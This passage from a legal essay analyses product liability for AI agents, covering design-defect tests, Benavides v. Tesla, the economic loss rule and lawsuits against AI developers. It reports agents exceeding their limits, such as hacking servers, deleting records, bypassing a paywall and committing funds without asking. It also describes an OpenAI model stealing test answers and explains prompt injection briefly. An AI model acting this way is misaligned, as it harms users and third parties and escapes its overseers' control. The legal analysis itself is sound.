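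The Restatement adopts the second test, but not every state does. In 2015, Florida's supreme court refused to make plaintiffs prove an alternative design, so plaintiffs in Florida may use either test. In California, once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This rule comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) and could matter a great deal in the ChatGPT cases.

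The consumer expectations test is easy to explain to a jury, and most patients would expect an agent to order the dose their doctor prescribed. But people also know that AI systems make mistakes. If expectations fall as mistakes become familiar, a developer could escape liability because everyone is used to its agent's errors. The test is also hard to apply to strangers, such as the owner of the server in example C, who had no expectations about an agent that someone else bought. In *Benavides*, where the victims were bystanders, Bloom asked what a reasonable consumer in the driver's position would have expected. By that standard, the server's owner has a decent claim, because few businesses buy a software agent expecting it to break into other people's computers.

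The risk-utility test is close to negligence. A jury in a negligence case often asks whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, and a jury applying the risk-utility test asks much the same question about a product feature. The overlap is hard to avoid because a challenged design can only be compared with what a sensible designer would have chosen, whereas a cracked bottle can be compared with its own design. The Restatement's commentary acknowledges that its rules on design and warnings serve the same general aims as negligence.

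Strict liability still differs from negligence. The jury judges the product rather than the people who made it, so the plaintiff doesn't have to show who at the company was careless or when. That is why the strict liability claim in *Fluor* survived a finding that Jeppesen was not negligent.

### A confirmation step in example A

We can illustrate the risk-utility test with invented numbers. Suppose the agent in example A places orders without asking anyone, and 40 sessions in every million end in a wrong order. If the agent first showed the patient the drug and dose and waited for a "yes", only 4 in every million would. A wrong order causes $20,000 in injury on average.

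| | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders per million sessions | 40 | 4 |
| Expected injury per million sessions | $800,000 | $80,000 |
| Expected injury per session | $0.80 | $0.08 |

The step prevents 72 cents of injury per session. If it costs 10 cents per session, it is a reasonable alternative design, and an agent without it is defective. Leaving it out is not a defect if it costs $1.00 per session, because it would then cost more than the injury it prevents.

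The screen costs almost nothing, so the parties would mostly argue about the patient's time. At $36 an hour, ten seconds of reading costs 10 cents. A step that takes 100 seconds, perhaps because the patient has to find the old bottle, costs $1.00.

Errors in the estimates would affect these results differently. If the step costs 10 cents, it pays for itself when it stops more than 5 wrong orders per million, so the patient can win even if most people click "yes" without looking. If it costs $1.00, it would have to stop more than 50 wrong orders per million, but there are only 40.

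But the patient can choose which alternative design to propose. Suppose the agent asked for confirmation only when the dose differed from the last order, which happened in one session out of 20. Even a $1.00 confirmation step would then cost an average of 5 cents per session, and it would probably catch most of the wrong doses. So a developer can't establish that its design was reasonable just by showing that a more expensive alternative would be wasteful.

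The patient must also prove that the missing step caused this particular injury. The step would have stopped 36 of the 40 wrong orders, so it is 90 percent likely to have stopped this one, and the law usually requires only more than 50 percent. If the step stopped only 16 of the 40, it would prevent 32 cents of injury and still be well worth its 10-cent cost, so an agent without it would be defective. Oddly, though, these figures alone would not prove any given patient's case, because the chance that the step would have helped that patient is only 40 percent. Each patient would need further evidence, such as a record showing that the error was one they would have noticed.

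A developer that includes the 10-cent step still injures 4 patients per million sessions. Under the risk-utility test, it owes them nothing unless they can identify another worthwhile precaution. Under the consumer-expectations test, they might recover, because patients expect the right dose however good the safeguards are. The choice of test therefore determines whether the developer or the patients bear the remaining 8 cents in injury costs.

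### Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides* is the best example so far of a jury deciding whether automated behavior was defective. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 miles an hour there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not warn him or apply its emergency brakes. It hit the Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, *Benavides* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party.

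Tesla had a good argument that McGee was to blame. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and later agreed that watching the road was his job. Tesla also argued that a manufacturer need not design a car that tolerates every error. In her June 2025 order, Bloom accepted that a manufacturer does not insure the public against all accidents, but held that an accident can have more than one legal cause. A jury could find that Autopilot had made McGee complacent.

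The alleged design defects were all choices about how much to let the software do:

- Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like Card Sound Road.
- The car judged whether the driver was paying attention from the force on the steering wheel. In three months, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, put the car in park and started again. Tesla recorded this without significantly restricting his use.
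- The car detected the obstacles and did nothing about them.

The first of these should worry agent developers most. A developer might prohibit users in its terms from ordering medicine with its agent, but still let the agent place the orders. If the software can recognize a pharmacy's website, the developer is in much the same position as Tesla, whose cars could detect the type of road from GPS.

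Bloom also sent the warning claim to the jury. She thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might not be obvious to people who had seen Tesla's marketing, even though drivers know that it is dangerous not to watch the road. One commercial said that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons". The messages on the car's screen told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but didn't mention injury or death, so she considered them closer to instructions than warnings. The manual did mention death, but McGee had not read it. His failure to read it would normally have ended the claim, but the manual was electronic and, according to the plaintiffs' expert, hard to reach.

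A notice under a chat window that AI can make mistakes would probably fare no better than Tesla's screen messages. Even a good warning would do little to prevent harm from an agent that works while its user sleeps. The Restatement's commentary also does not let a maker substitute a warning for a safer design it could reasonably have adopted.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla liable, assigning 33 percent of the fault to the company and 67 percent to McGee, according to Fintool. Tesla owed $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. It had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, Electrek (2026) reported. Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

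Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Business groups make the fullest case for reversal in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect a car to restrict where Autopilot worked, watch the driver with a camera, or brake for hazards outside its lane. Such braking could also make a car stop suddenly for a danger that isn't there, and the car behind might hit it. They warn that companies will leave out a safety feature if adding it exposes them to liability for not adding others.

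The objection about phantom braking is serious, and the risk-utility test exists to weigh such tradeoffs. The objection is much weaker against limiting Autopilot to suitable roads, because that limit would not make the car brake. The warning about deterrence also depends on the assumption that Autopilot made the road safer overall, but the plaintiffs argued that it made drivers less attentive.

Other briefs focus on the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation objects to punishing Tesla when the jury put most of the blame on the driver (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).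 The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. A decision that overturned only the punitive award would leave the jury's findings on design and warnings in place.

### Careful people and rival models

Neither design test involves comparing the agent with a careful pharmacist, though a jury in example A will be tempted to do so. That comparison could lead the jury to clear a defective agent or to find fault with one that is not defective. Suppose human clerks make 400 wrong orders per million. An agent that makes 40 is ten times safer, but it is still defective if a 10-cent confirmation step would eliminate 36 of them. An agent that makes more mistakes than the clerks might pass the risk-utility test if nobody could have built a better one, although patients could fairly say they expected it to be at least as reliable as a person.

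If developers advertise that their agents outperform people, courts may treat those claims as evidence of what consumers expect. Before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had claimed that cars with Autopilot were safer than human drivers, and the company had published a report making a similar claim. Bloom cited both as reasons why a consumer might trust the car to avoid a collision.

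Rival products are more useful evidence because they show what was feasible. The *Benavides* plaintiffs pointed to General Motors' Super Cruise, which worked only on roads that suited it. Tesla replied that Super Cruise needed stricter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Bloom let the jury decide how much that difference mattered.

A rival AI model is harder to use in this way than a rival's feature. The rival model may have a lower error rate because it costs ten times as much to run, or because its maker trained it a year later, and the defendant could not have just copied it. But almost any developer could add a limit on dose changes to the program around its model. Plaintiffs will probably do better arguing that the agent lacked a particular safeguard than arguing that the developer did not have the best model.

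### Attacks and updates

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. An attacker could use this to make the agent in example A double a dose. The developer would argue that the attacker, not the design, caused the injury.

*Benavides* offers the patient a partial answer. McGee's carelessness did not excuse Tesla, because a jury could find that it was a foreseeable result of the design. Developers have known about prompt injection for years, so they would struggle to argue that they couldn't foresee it. But McGee was only careless, and courts are often more willing to excuse a defendant when someone else's deliberate crime contributed to the harm. The patient's case is strongest if an ordinary safeguard would have worked whatever the attacker wrote. The confirmation step might be one, because a patient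 who takes 10 milligrams could notice a 20 on the screen without knowing that anyone had attacked the agent. It would fail if the attack also changed what the screen shows.

Because developers update their agents, a court must decide which version the jury should judge, and by what standard. Under Florida law, courts judge a design by the state of the art "at the time of manufacture", which for McGee's car meant 2019. An agent on the developer's servers has no single date of manufacture. The developer can change it overnight for every customer, so a court could reasonably treat each session as a new supply of the product and ask what safeguards were available that day. A developer that learned of the 40 wrong orders in March and had a cheap fix ready would then struggle to defend a claim over an injury in June. This rule would be harsher for software than for cars, but a developer can fix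 an agent without a recall.

An update can also introduce a defect. If wrong orders rise from 4 to 40 per million after a new release, the earlier version is an unusually convincing alternative design because the developer had already built and sold it.

If the developer adds the safeguard only after the accident, federal courts do not let the plaintiff use that fix to prove that the original design was defective, because allowing this might discourage companies from making repairs. The plaintiff can still use it to show that the safeguard was possible if the company disputes that. California does not apply its version of this ban to strict liability claims, which is another advantage for plaintiffs there.

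### Logs, test records and experts

The patient in example A starts with one injury but would need evidence for four numbers: the error rate without the step, the error rate with it, the average injury and the cost of the step. The developer or the deployer holds most of that evidence.

The log of the patient's own session can show what went wrong. It should contain the request, the prescription the agent retrieved, the tool call with the drug and dose, and the pharmacy's reply. If the retrieved prescription was for 10 milligrams and the tool call ordered 20, the agent introduced the error. If the database already listed 20, the patient should probably look for the cause outside the agent.

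In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes making agents' activity logs the main evidence in lawsuits over agents, because they show where an agent went beyond the task its user had authorized. In one of Yao's examples, from a *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship. A log should show when the agent made the commitment and whether it asked him first. Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would require developers to build agents that check their limits, confirm important steps and keep usable records.

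One log is not enough to establish an error rate, however, and an outside expert would have difficulty finding such a rare fault by testing. If the true rate were 40 errors per million, an expert who ran the agent 10,000 times would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no wrong orders. The patient would need the developer's records of millions of real sessions, along with customer complaints and the results of any trial of a confirmation step. The patient might also learn from those records that the developer had considered the step and what it expected the step to cost. Medical bills and pharmacy data could help the patient estimate the average injury.

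Companies do not always hand over such records willingly. Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit* reports that the family of a 19-year-old woman asked a Florida court to punish Tesla for repeatedly refusing to produce records of impact tests on the underside of its cars. Plaintiffs may also have to argue for permission to use the evidence they obtain. Before the *Benavides* trial, the parties disputed whether the jury should hear about other Autopilot incidents, according to Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). The European Union's new product liability rules ease the problem by letting courts presume a defect in some circumstances. In the United States, a lawyer for the patient should demand early that the developer preserve the exact version of the model and its settings so that an expert can test them.

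Florida requires expert testimony to prove a design defect, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida applied that requirement fairly strictly. Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' two main experts, used the car's log and video to show that it detected the obstacles but did not brake or warn the driver. Judge Bloom let the jury hear that testimony. The other expert, Mary Cummings, could not say whether the emergency brakes had failed on their own or Autopilot had suppressed them, because the systems depended on one another in ways that outsiders could not see. The design claim still went to trial, which should reassure plaintiffs who cannot explain what happened inside a model.

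Bloom excluded two of Moore's other opinions. Moore said that Tesla exposed McGee to a significant risk by selling software still in "beta", but he did not explain what Tesla meant by the word or why it made the car more dangerous. He also said that Tesla should have trained its customers better, but did not say what the training should have covered. An expert who testifies only that a developer should have made its agent safer would probably face the same objection. The patient would do better to hire an expert who can build the confirmation screen, replay the sessions that went wrong and count how many of the errors a patient would have seen.

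## Which losses and which companies product liability reaches

Even if an AI agent is a defective product, strict liability covers only certain losses and only certain companies. When a power tool cuts someone's hand, strict liability clearly covers the injury, and the manufacturer is easy to identify. But AI agents mostly cause financial losses, which are less clearly covered, and several companies usually contribute to each agent.

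### The economic loss rule

The economic loss rule bars most tort claims for purely financial loss when a defect has not injured anyone or damaged other property. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Seely v. White Motor Co.* (1965), which Traynor wrote two years after *Greenman*. Seely bought a truck for heavy hauling, but it bounced violently, or "galloped". The dealer tried for 11 months to fix it. Then the brakes failed on a turn and the truck overturned, causing damage that cost Seely $5,466 to repair. He could not recover the repair costs because he did not prove that the galloping caused the accident. He did recover about $20,900 for lost profits and his payments on the truck, but only because the manufacturer had promised in writing that its trucks were free from defects.

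Traynor explained that a manufacturer has to meet a standard of safety whatever it has promised, but does not have to guarantee that its product will suit a customer's business unless it agrees to. The truck's next owner drove it 82,000 miles without unusual trouble, so the demands of Seely's work may have caused the galloping. Under strict liability, the manufacturer would have owed lost profits to any trucker whose needs its trucks did not meet, even if the trucker had mentioned those needs only to the dealer.

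In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously adopted a similar rule for maritime cases, holding that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty in tort to prevent a product from damaging itself. Turbines had failed on several supertankers, and the companies that chartered the ships sought more than $8 million for repairs and lost income. One ship had gone through a severe storm without full power, and a judge in the court below would have allowed the claim over that ship because it was a near miss. Justice Blackmun, writing for the Court, thought that rules based on the degree of danger were too vague for manufacturers to plan around.

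He also explained why financial loss deserves less protection than injury. An injury can be a disaster that the victim could not prepare for, but a business can insure itself against a breakdown. It can also negotiate a warranty, or accept a weaker one and pay less. Financial losses also spread from one company to another. If the charterers could sue over the delays, the companies that hired the ships from them might sue too, and so might the charterers' customers.

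Most states follow *Seely*. Under the 1998 Restatement, a plaintiff can recover a financial loss that results from bodily injury or from damage to property other than the product. Some courts had found it arbitrary to let a plaintiff with a broken arm recover lost income but not a plaintiff who lost only income, and Blackmun conceded that this view raised legitimate questions.

### How the rule applies to the three examples

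Under this rule, the patient in example A can claim lost wages as well as hospital bills, because the wrong dose caused a bodily injury. If the patient had noticed that the tablets were wrong and thrown them away, the only loss would be the price of the prescription, and the remedy would be a refund rather than a product liability claim.

Most of the losses in example C fall outside strict liability. The server's owner has to pay engineers to find out what the agent did, change the passwords and warn customers. The agent only copied the data, so the originals are still there. The people described in the data have lost some privacy, which is neither a bodily injury nor damage to property. If the agent also deleted records, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in one of the 2026 break-ins, the owner could argue, like the firm in example B, that lost data is damaged property.

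The economic loss rule is harder to justify in example C than in the cases that created it. Seely had a written warranty, and the charterers in *East River* had agreed by contract who would pay for repairs. The server's owner never dealt with the developer, so it could not negotiate a warranty or a lower price for going without one. Blackmun's concern about unlimited damages still applies, because a break-in at a company that hosts other firms' software could interrupt thousands of businesses. A court could address that concern by letting the server's owner sue but not the owner's customers. However, the Restatement's rule on strict liability has no such exception for plaintiffs who never dealt with the developer.

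Agents act through software, so they can injure someone only if that software is connected to something physical, such as a pharmacy or a vehicle. The complaint in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC*, the November 2026 suit that cites the false police tip, begins with a list of recent incidents. Besides that tip and the Australian break-in, it alleges that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. None of these incidents involved a bodily injury or a broken object, although the lawyers presumably picked the most alarming ones they could find. So even if every court held that agents are products, strict liability might cover only a small share of the harm they cause.

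### Whether lost data is damaged property

The firm in example B has to show that its database was property and that it was separate from the product that failed. The second point should be easy to show, because the database was never part of the coding agent. By contrast, when a hard drive fails and its owner's files are lost, courts have tended to treat the loss as part of the drive's failure.

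The U.S. Supreme Court's *Saratoga Fishing Co. v. J. M. Martinac & Co.* (1997) also helps the firm. The first owner of a fishing boat added a skiff, a net and spare parts before selling it. The boat later caught fire and sank. The Court held that the added equipment was "other property", so the second owner could recover its value in tort, though not the value of the boat as originally built. Records that a customer puts into software are more like the added equipment than the original boat.

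Whether data is property at all is less clear. Courts have often considered this in disputes over general liability insurance, which covers a business when it damages other people's tangible property. In *America Online, Inc. v. St. Paul Mercury Insurance* (2002), customers had complained that version 5.0 of AOL's software damaged their computers, data and other programs. A federal court in Virginia held that the insurer did not have to defend AOL against these complaints. The appeals court agreed. It compared data to the combination of a lock, reasoning that changing the combination makes the lock useless but does not damage it.

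A New Mexico appeals court reached the opposite result in a case about Computer Corner, a repair business. According to FindLaw, the court held that lost data counts as damage to "other property" under a liability policy.

The comparison with a lock fits scrambled settings better than a deleted database. AOL's customers could reinstall their software, much as a locksmith can reset a lock, but the firm in example B has lost its records. A defective heater that burned the firm's paper ledgers would clearly have damaged property, even though almost all of a ledger's value lies in what is written in it. Insurance cases are also an imperfect guide to tort law, because judges in those cases are interpreting the wording of a policy and usually resolve ambiguities against the insurer.

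Judges in tort cases also disagree about whether the economic loss rule bars claims for lost data. *Negligence* (2026), a case digest, reports a ruling on a ransomware attack in which a company called Cavalry lost all its electronic data. The judge held that this loss was "sufficiently tangible" to count as property damage, so the rule did not bar the claim. In *Mentis Sciences, Inc. v. Pittsburgh Networks, LLC* (2020), the New Hampshire Supreme Court held that the rule did bar a negligence claim by an engineering firm that had lost data. The firm said that it would have to repeat expensive tests and could not bid on projects worth potentially millions of dollars.

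Cavalry's loss was total, which may limit how far the ruling applies. A firm that can restore most of its database from last week's backup has a weaker argument, and a firm that only lost access for a while has an even weaker one. When a cyberattack shut down CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, one dealership lost access to the systems it used for sales and repairs. Its insurer sued CDK to recover the loss, but the court held that the loss was purely economic, according to White and Williams' *Economic Loss Doctrine Limits Recovery in Illinois Cyberattack Litigation*.

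Another approach is to treat the deletion of data as damage to the disk that stored it. SCL's *Data as a Form of Property in Commercial Contracts* describes an English decision under which deleting data damages the disk if it makes the disk less valuable to its owner. This would help a firm that owns its servers. But many firms keep their databases on rented cloud storage, where the disk belongs to another company and will still work for the next customer. It would be odd if a firm's rights depended on whether it rented its disks.

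What the firm can recover depends on whether the data counts as property. Suppose the firm spends $50,000 rebuilding the database and meanwhile loses $200,000 in sales. If the data is property, the lost sales result from property damage, and the firm can claim the full $250,000. If not, it recovers nothing under strict liability. The European Union has dealt with lost data by statute, but American courts are still deciding the question case by case.

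### What contracts change

The firm in example B can recover more under a contract than in tort, because a buyer can recover lost profits for a broken warranty, as Seely did. But the seller usually writes the contract. The software agreement in *Princeton Community Hospital v. Nuance* (2020) excludes lost profits, lost customers and "loss of use of any software or Data", but not liability for death or personal injury caused by the company's negligence in providing services on site. The company therefore remains liable for some of the harm that tort law would cover anyway, but not for the financial losses against which the contract was the customer's main protection.

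In *Mentis*, the engineering firm lost its contract claim under a similar clause because the court treated even the cost of recreating the data as an excluded loss. Other contracts cap damages at the fees the customer has paid. If the firm in example B pays $200 a month and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most $2,400 of its $250,000 loss.

Blackmun would reply that the firm paid less because it accepted this risk. That argument is more convincing for supertankers than for a subscription whose terms nobody negotiated. But a developer could hardly promise to replace any customer's business records for $200 a month, and a firm that wants more protection can keep backups or buy insurance.

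These terms have much less effect when someone is physically injured. Traynor wrote in *Seely* that a manufacturer cannot disclaim strict liability, because one purpose of the rule is to stop manufacturers from defining their own responsibility. The patient in example A could therefore sue even after clicking "I agree". Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a clause that limits damages for bodily injury from consumer goods is also presumed unconscionable, but a clause that limits damages for commercial losses is not.

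The developer's terms also don't limit what it owes to strangers, who never agreed to them. This doesn't help the server's owner in example C if the economic loss rule bars the claim. But if an agent deletes a stranger's database in a state that treats data as property, the stranger can claim the whole loss, while a paying customer with the same loss gets only $2,400. A developer can protect itself by having the deployer promise to reimburse it for such claims, but this doesn't change what the stranger can recover.

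### Which company made the agent

Suppose in example A one company trains the model, a second builds it into a refill assistant, and a clinic offers the assistant to its patients. The second company is the easiest to hold liable as a maker, because it sells the finished product and is responsible for the parts it chose. In *MacPherson*, the wheel that collapsed came from another manufacturer, but Buick was still liable because it should have inspected the wheel. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to prove that Buick should have inspected it.

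The clinic is probably not a seller, because courts generally hold that hospitals provide a service, even when they use a defective device to do it. The patient would therefore have to show that the clinic was careless, for example in choosing the assistant or ignoring complaints about it.

The company that trained the model supplied a component. Under Section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

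Judge Conway of the Middle District of Florida applied this rule to the claims against Google in *Garcia*. Google argued that the app contained no proprietary Google parts. Conway agreed that Google would not be liable as a component maker if the founders had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. She cited a decision that a drug company does not supply a component to a generic manufacturer that copies its label. But the complaint also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the underlying model was first built at Google. If so, Google could be liable as a component maker.

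Conway also relied on Google's supply of cloud computing. According to the complaint, the app "wouldn't be a product" without it. This is a weaker reason, because almost any online business would fail without its servers. A factory would likewise fail without electricity, but nobody treats the power company as a maker of the factory's goods. Conway herself cited a ruling that designing seats together with a carmaker did not by itself mean the seat manufacturer had substantially participated in integrating them into the car.

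Conway let a second claim against Google proceed, for knowingly helping Character Technologies to distribute a defective product. This claim requires both actual knowledge and substantial help. The complaint's evidence of knowledge was largely research by Google's own employees into the dangers of its models. On substantial help, Conway contrasted Google's services, which were tailored to Character Technologies, with a Supreme Court case in which Twitter had offered terrorists only what it offered everyone. A developer that sells identical access to its model to thousands of businesses looks more like Twitter, while one that sends engineers to help a customer build its agent looks more like Google as the complaint describes it.

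The company that builds the assistant would be responsible for adding a confirmation screen or a limit on dose changes. If the defect is the lack of such a safeguard, the model's developer can argue that its component worked properly and that the builder assembled the product badly. The patient has a better claim against the developer if the fault is in the model, for example if the model is unusually vulnerable to prompt injection. Many developers also sell their own finished agents, and then they are responsible for both the model and the product built on it.

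A company that changes a product may relieve the original maker of liability, since section 402A covers only products that reach the user without substantial change. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-molding machine, and a worker caught his hand in it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, even though it knew about the change. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), however, the same court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of removing a guard.

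These cases matter most for open-weight models, whose trained numbers anyone can download, run and alter. If a company retrains such a model to remove its safeguards and an agent built on it injures someone, the developer can argue that the company's change, like the hole cut in the gate, caused the injury. The argument fails if the injury came from a fault that was in the model all along. The developer might also cite Conway's remark about technology that Google had made public. But downloading a model is different from copying a published method, because the model becomes part of the finished agent.

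A company that releases a free model to attract paying customers is doing much the same as one that gives out free samples, which the Restatement covers even though no one pays for them. A university that publishes a model for research has a better argument that it is not a seller. Neither can recall or update copies that others have downloaded, so an open-weight developer that learns of a fault has fewer ways to prevent the next injury.

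A user's actions can also break the causal link between the developer and the harm. If a user orders an agent to break into a server, the developer will argue that the user's crime caused the loss. In Cavalry's case, the judge declined to decide a similar defense at an early stage because it depended partly on whether the defendants could have foreseen the attack. In example C, no one gave such an order, and the developer might blame the agent. But Yao notes that a 2025 California law, AB 316, prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a defense in itself.

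### Treating the agent like an employee

A victim may prefer to sue the deployer, which is often the only company the victim has heard of. Under vicarious liability, an employer has to pay for torts its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully. If a clerk at the clinic carelessly orders the wrong dose, the clinic owes the patient damages, and the patient's claim doesn't depend on product liability law.

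American law does not extend this rule to software. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement of agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others, computer programs cannot be legal agents and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that the law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has addressed the matter. When an object causes harm, courts look for a person or company to hold responsible.

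But a company is not responsible for every failure of its tools. A driver whose well-maintained brakes suddenly fail has not been negligent. Similarly, a clinic could argue that it chose a reputable AI assistant and checked it sensibly. If that argument succeeded, the clinic would have reduced its liability by replacing a clerk with software, even if the software made the same mistake.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that a company should not owe a lower duty of care because it uses an AI system in place of a person. They write that since AI systems have no intentions for a court to examine, the law should hold the people and companies behind them to objective standards, such as reasonable care.

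On this approach, the court in example A could ask whether a careful clerk would have ordered 20 milligrams. Neither design test includes that question. Even an agent with every worthwhile safeguard will make a few mistakes that no careful clerk would make. A patient harmed by such a mistake would lose under the risk-utility test but could win against the clinic if courts judged the agent's order as they would a clerk's.

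The best-known case against a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, an argument it called "remarkable". It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

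Moffatt's loss was purely financial, so strict product liability would not have covered it. He won on negligent misrepresentation, a tort that applies when someone carelessly gives false information to a person who reasonably relies on it. American courts also recognize a version of this tort. A customer who trusted a company's chatbot could use it, but the server's owner in example C could not, because the agent told the owner nothing. Since the tribunal faulted Air Canada's own lack of care, the case does not establish that companies are liable for their software as they are for their employees. The decision also does not bind other courts.

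Yao proposes dividing responsibility according to how the user and the agent shared the planning:

- If the user controls each step, the agent is a tool, and ordinary product law applies.
- If the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, the user resembles someone who hires an independent contractor and is ordinarily not liable for how the contractor does the job. Responsibility moves toward the developer or deployer that let the agent take risky steps without confirmation.
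- If a person follows the agent's advice, responsibility depends on whether the system made its uncertainty clear. Yao's example is the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.
- If the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it, Yao compares it to an employee who has gone off on a "frolic", meaning private business unrelated to the job. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design defect.

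A court would apply these categories to the harmful step rather than the whole run, using the log to check whether a chain of steps connects the user's goal to the harm. Such a chain probably exists in example B, since the agent deleted the database while working on the client's software. The Hugging Face break-in would probably not count as a frolic either, because stealing the test answers was a forbidden way of doing the task that OpenAI had given its models.

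Yao's comparison with contractors could reward carelessness. A business that gives its agent a vague goal and never looks at the details has less control over the means than one that supervises closely, so it would bear less responsibility. Yao partly addresses this by assigning some fault to users who knowingly give an agent blanket authority. The two earlier obstacles also remain wherever the proposal relies on product liability. Yao suggests a design defect claim as one possible route for the unwanted Davos sponsorship, but the user's loss was purely financial, so the economic loss rule would normally bar the claim.

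### Suing for an injunction

The plaintiffs in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC* do not have to show that AI models are products or that anyone has suffered a recoverable injury, because they rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12, 2026. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

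According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint identifies five such practices. Three involve deploying AI: systems that hack other people's computers, systems that can escape their developers' control, and advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks. The other two are AI that improves itself and the pursuit of AI at or above human level. The plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, a tort that covers unreasonable interference with rights the whole public shares, such as health and safety.

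Financial loss helps these plaintiffs, although it would defeat most product claims. A private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property, and the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023, the state's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a medical association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy.

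The plaintiffs still have to persuade a judge that the practices are unlawful, which is easier for breaking into computers than for trying to build a more capable model. They are also asking one state court to halt much of an industry, partly because of harms that have not happened yet. Bot Mutiny found no ruling as of November 13. Even if the plaintiffs won completely, the patient, the firm and the server's owner in the three examples would get no compensation, because the statute does not provide for damages in private suits.

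## Statutes and bills that define software or AI as a product

American courts are still deciding case by case whether software and AI are products, but a legislature can settle the question by defining the term. The European Union has done so, and software counts as a product there from December 9, 2026. Several American bills would have a similar effect for AI, but none had become law by early December 2026. Britain still limits strict product liability to goods and electricity.

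### What counts as a product in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly includes software in its definition of a product. The 1985 product liability law it replaces did not mention software. The new directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, state that software includes AI systems. They also state that software is a product whether it sits on the customer's device, runs in the cloud or comes as a subscription. A developer in Europe therefore gains little by arguing that it only licenses its agent or provides a service.

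The same recital says that information is not a product, and gives media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software" as examples. Another recital treats a digital file as a product if it automatically controls a machine such as a lathe or a 3D printer. An e-book that gave the same measurements for a machinist to read would count as information, so it would not be a product. American plaintiffs would like courts to draw much the same distinction between an AI agent's tool calls and the text it writes.

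Europe's exclusion of information matches a 2021 ruling of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, known as *Krone*. An Austrian newspaper had published a column recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain, but the column gave the treatment time as two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, had a toxic skin reaction and claimed 4,400 euros from the publisher. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was not a characteristic of the printed paper itself. The publisher could still have been liable under national negligence law. Sneed had separated the mushroom book from its contents in much the same way.

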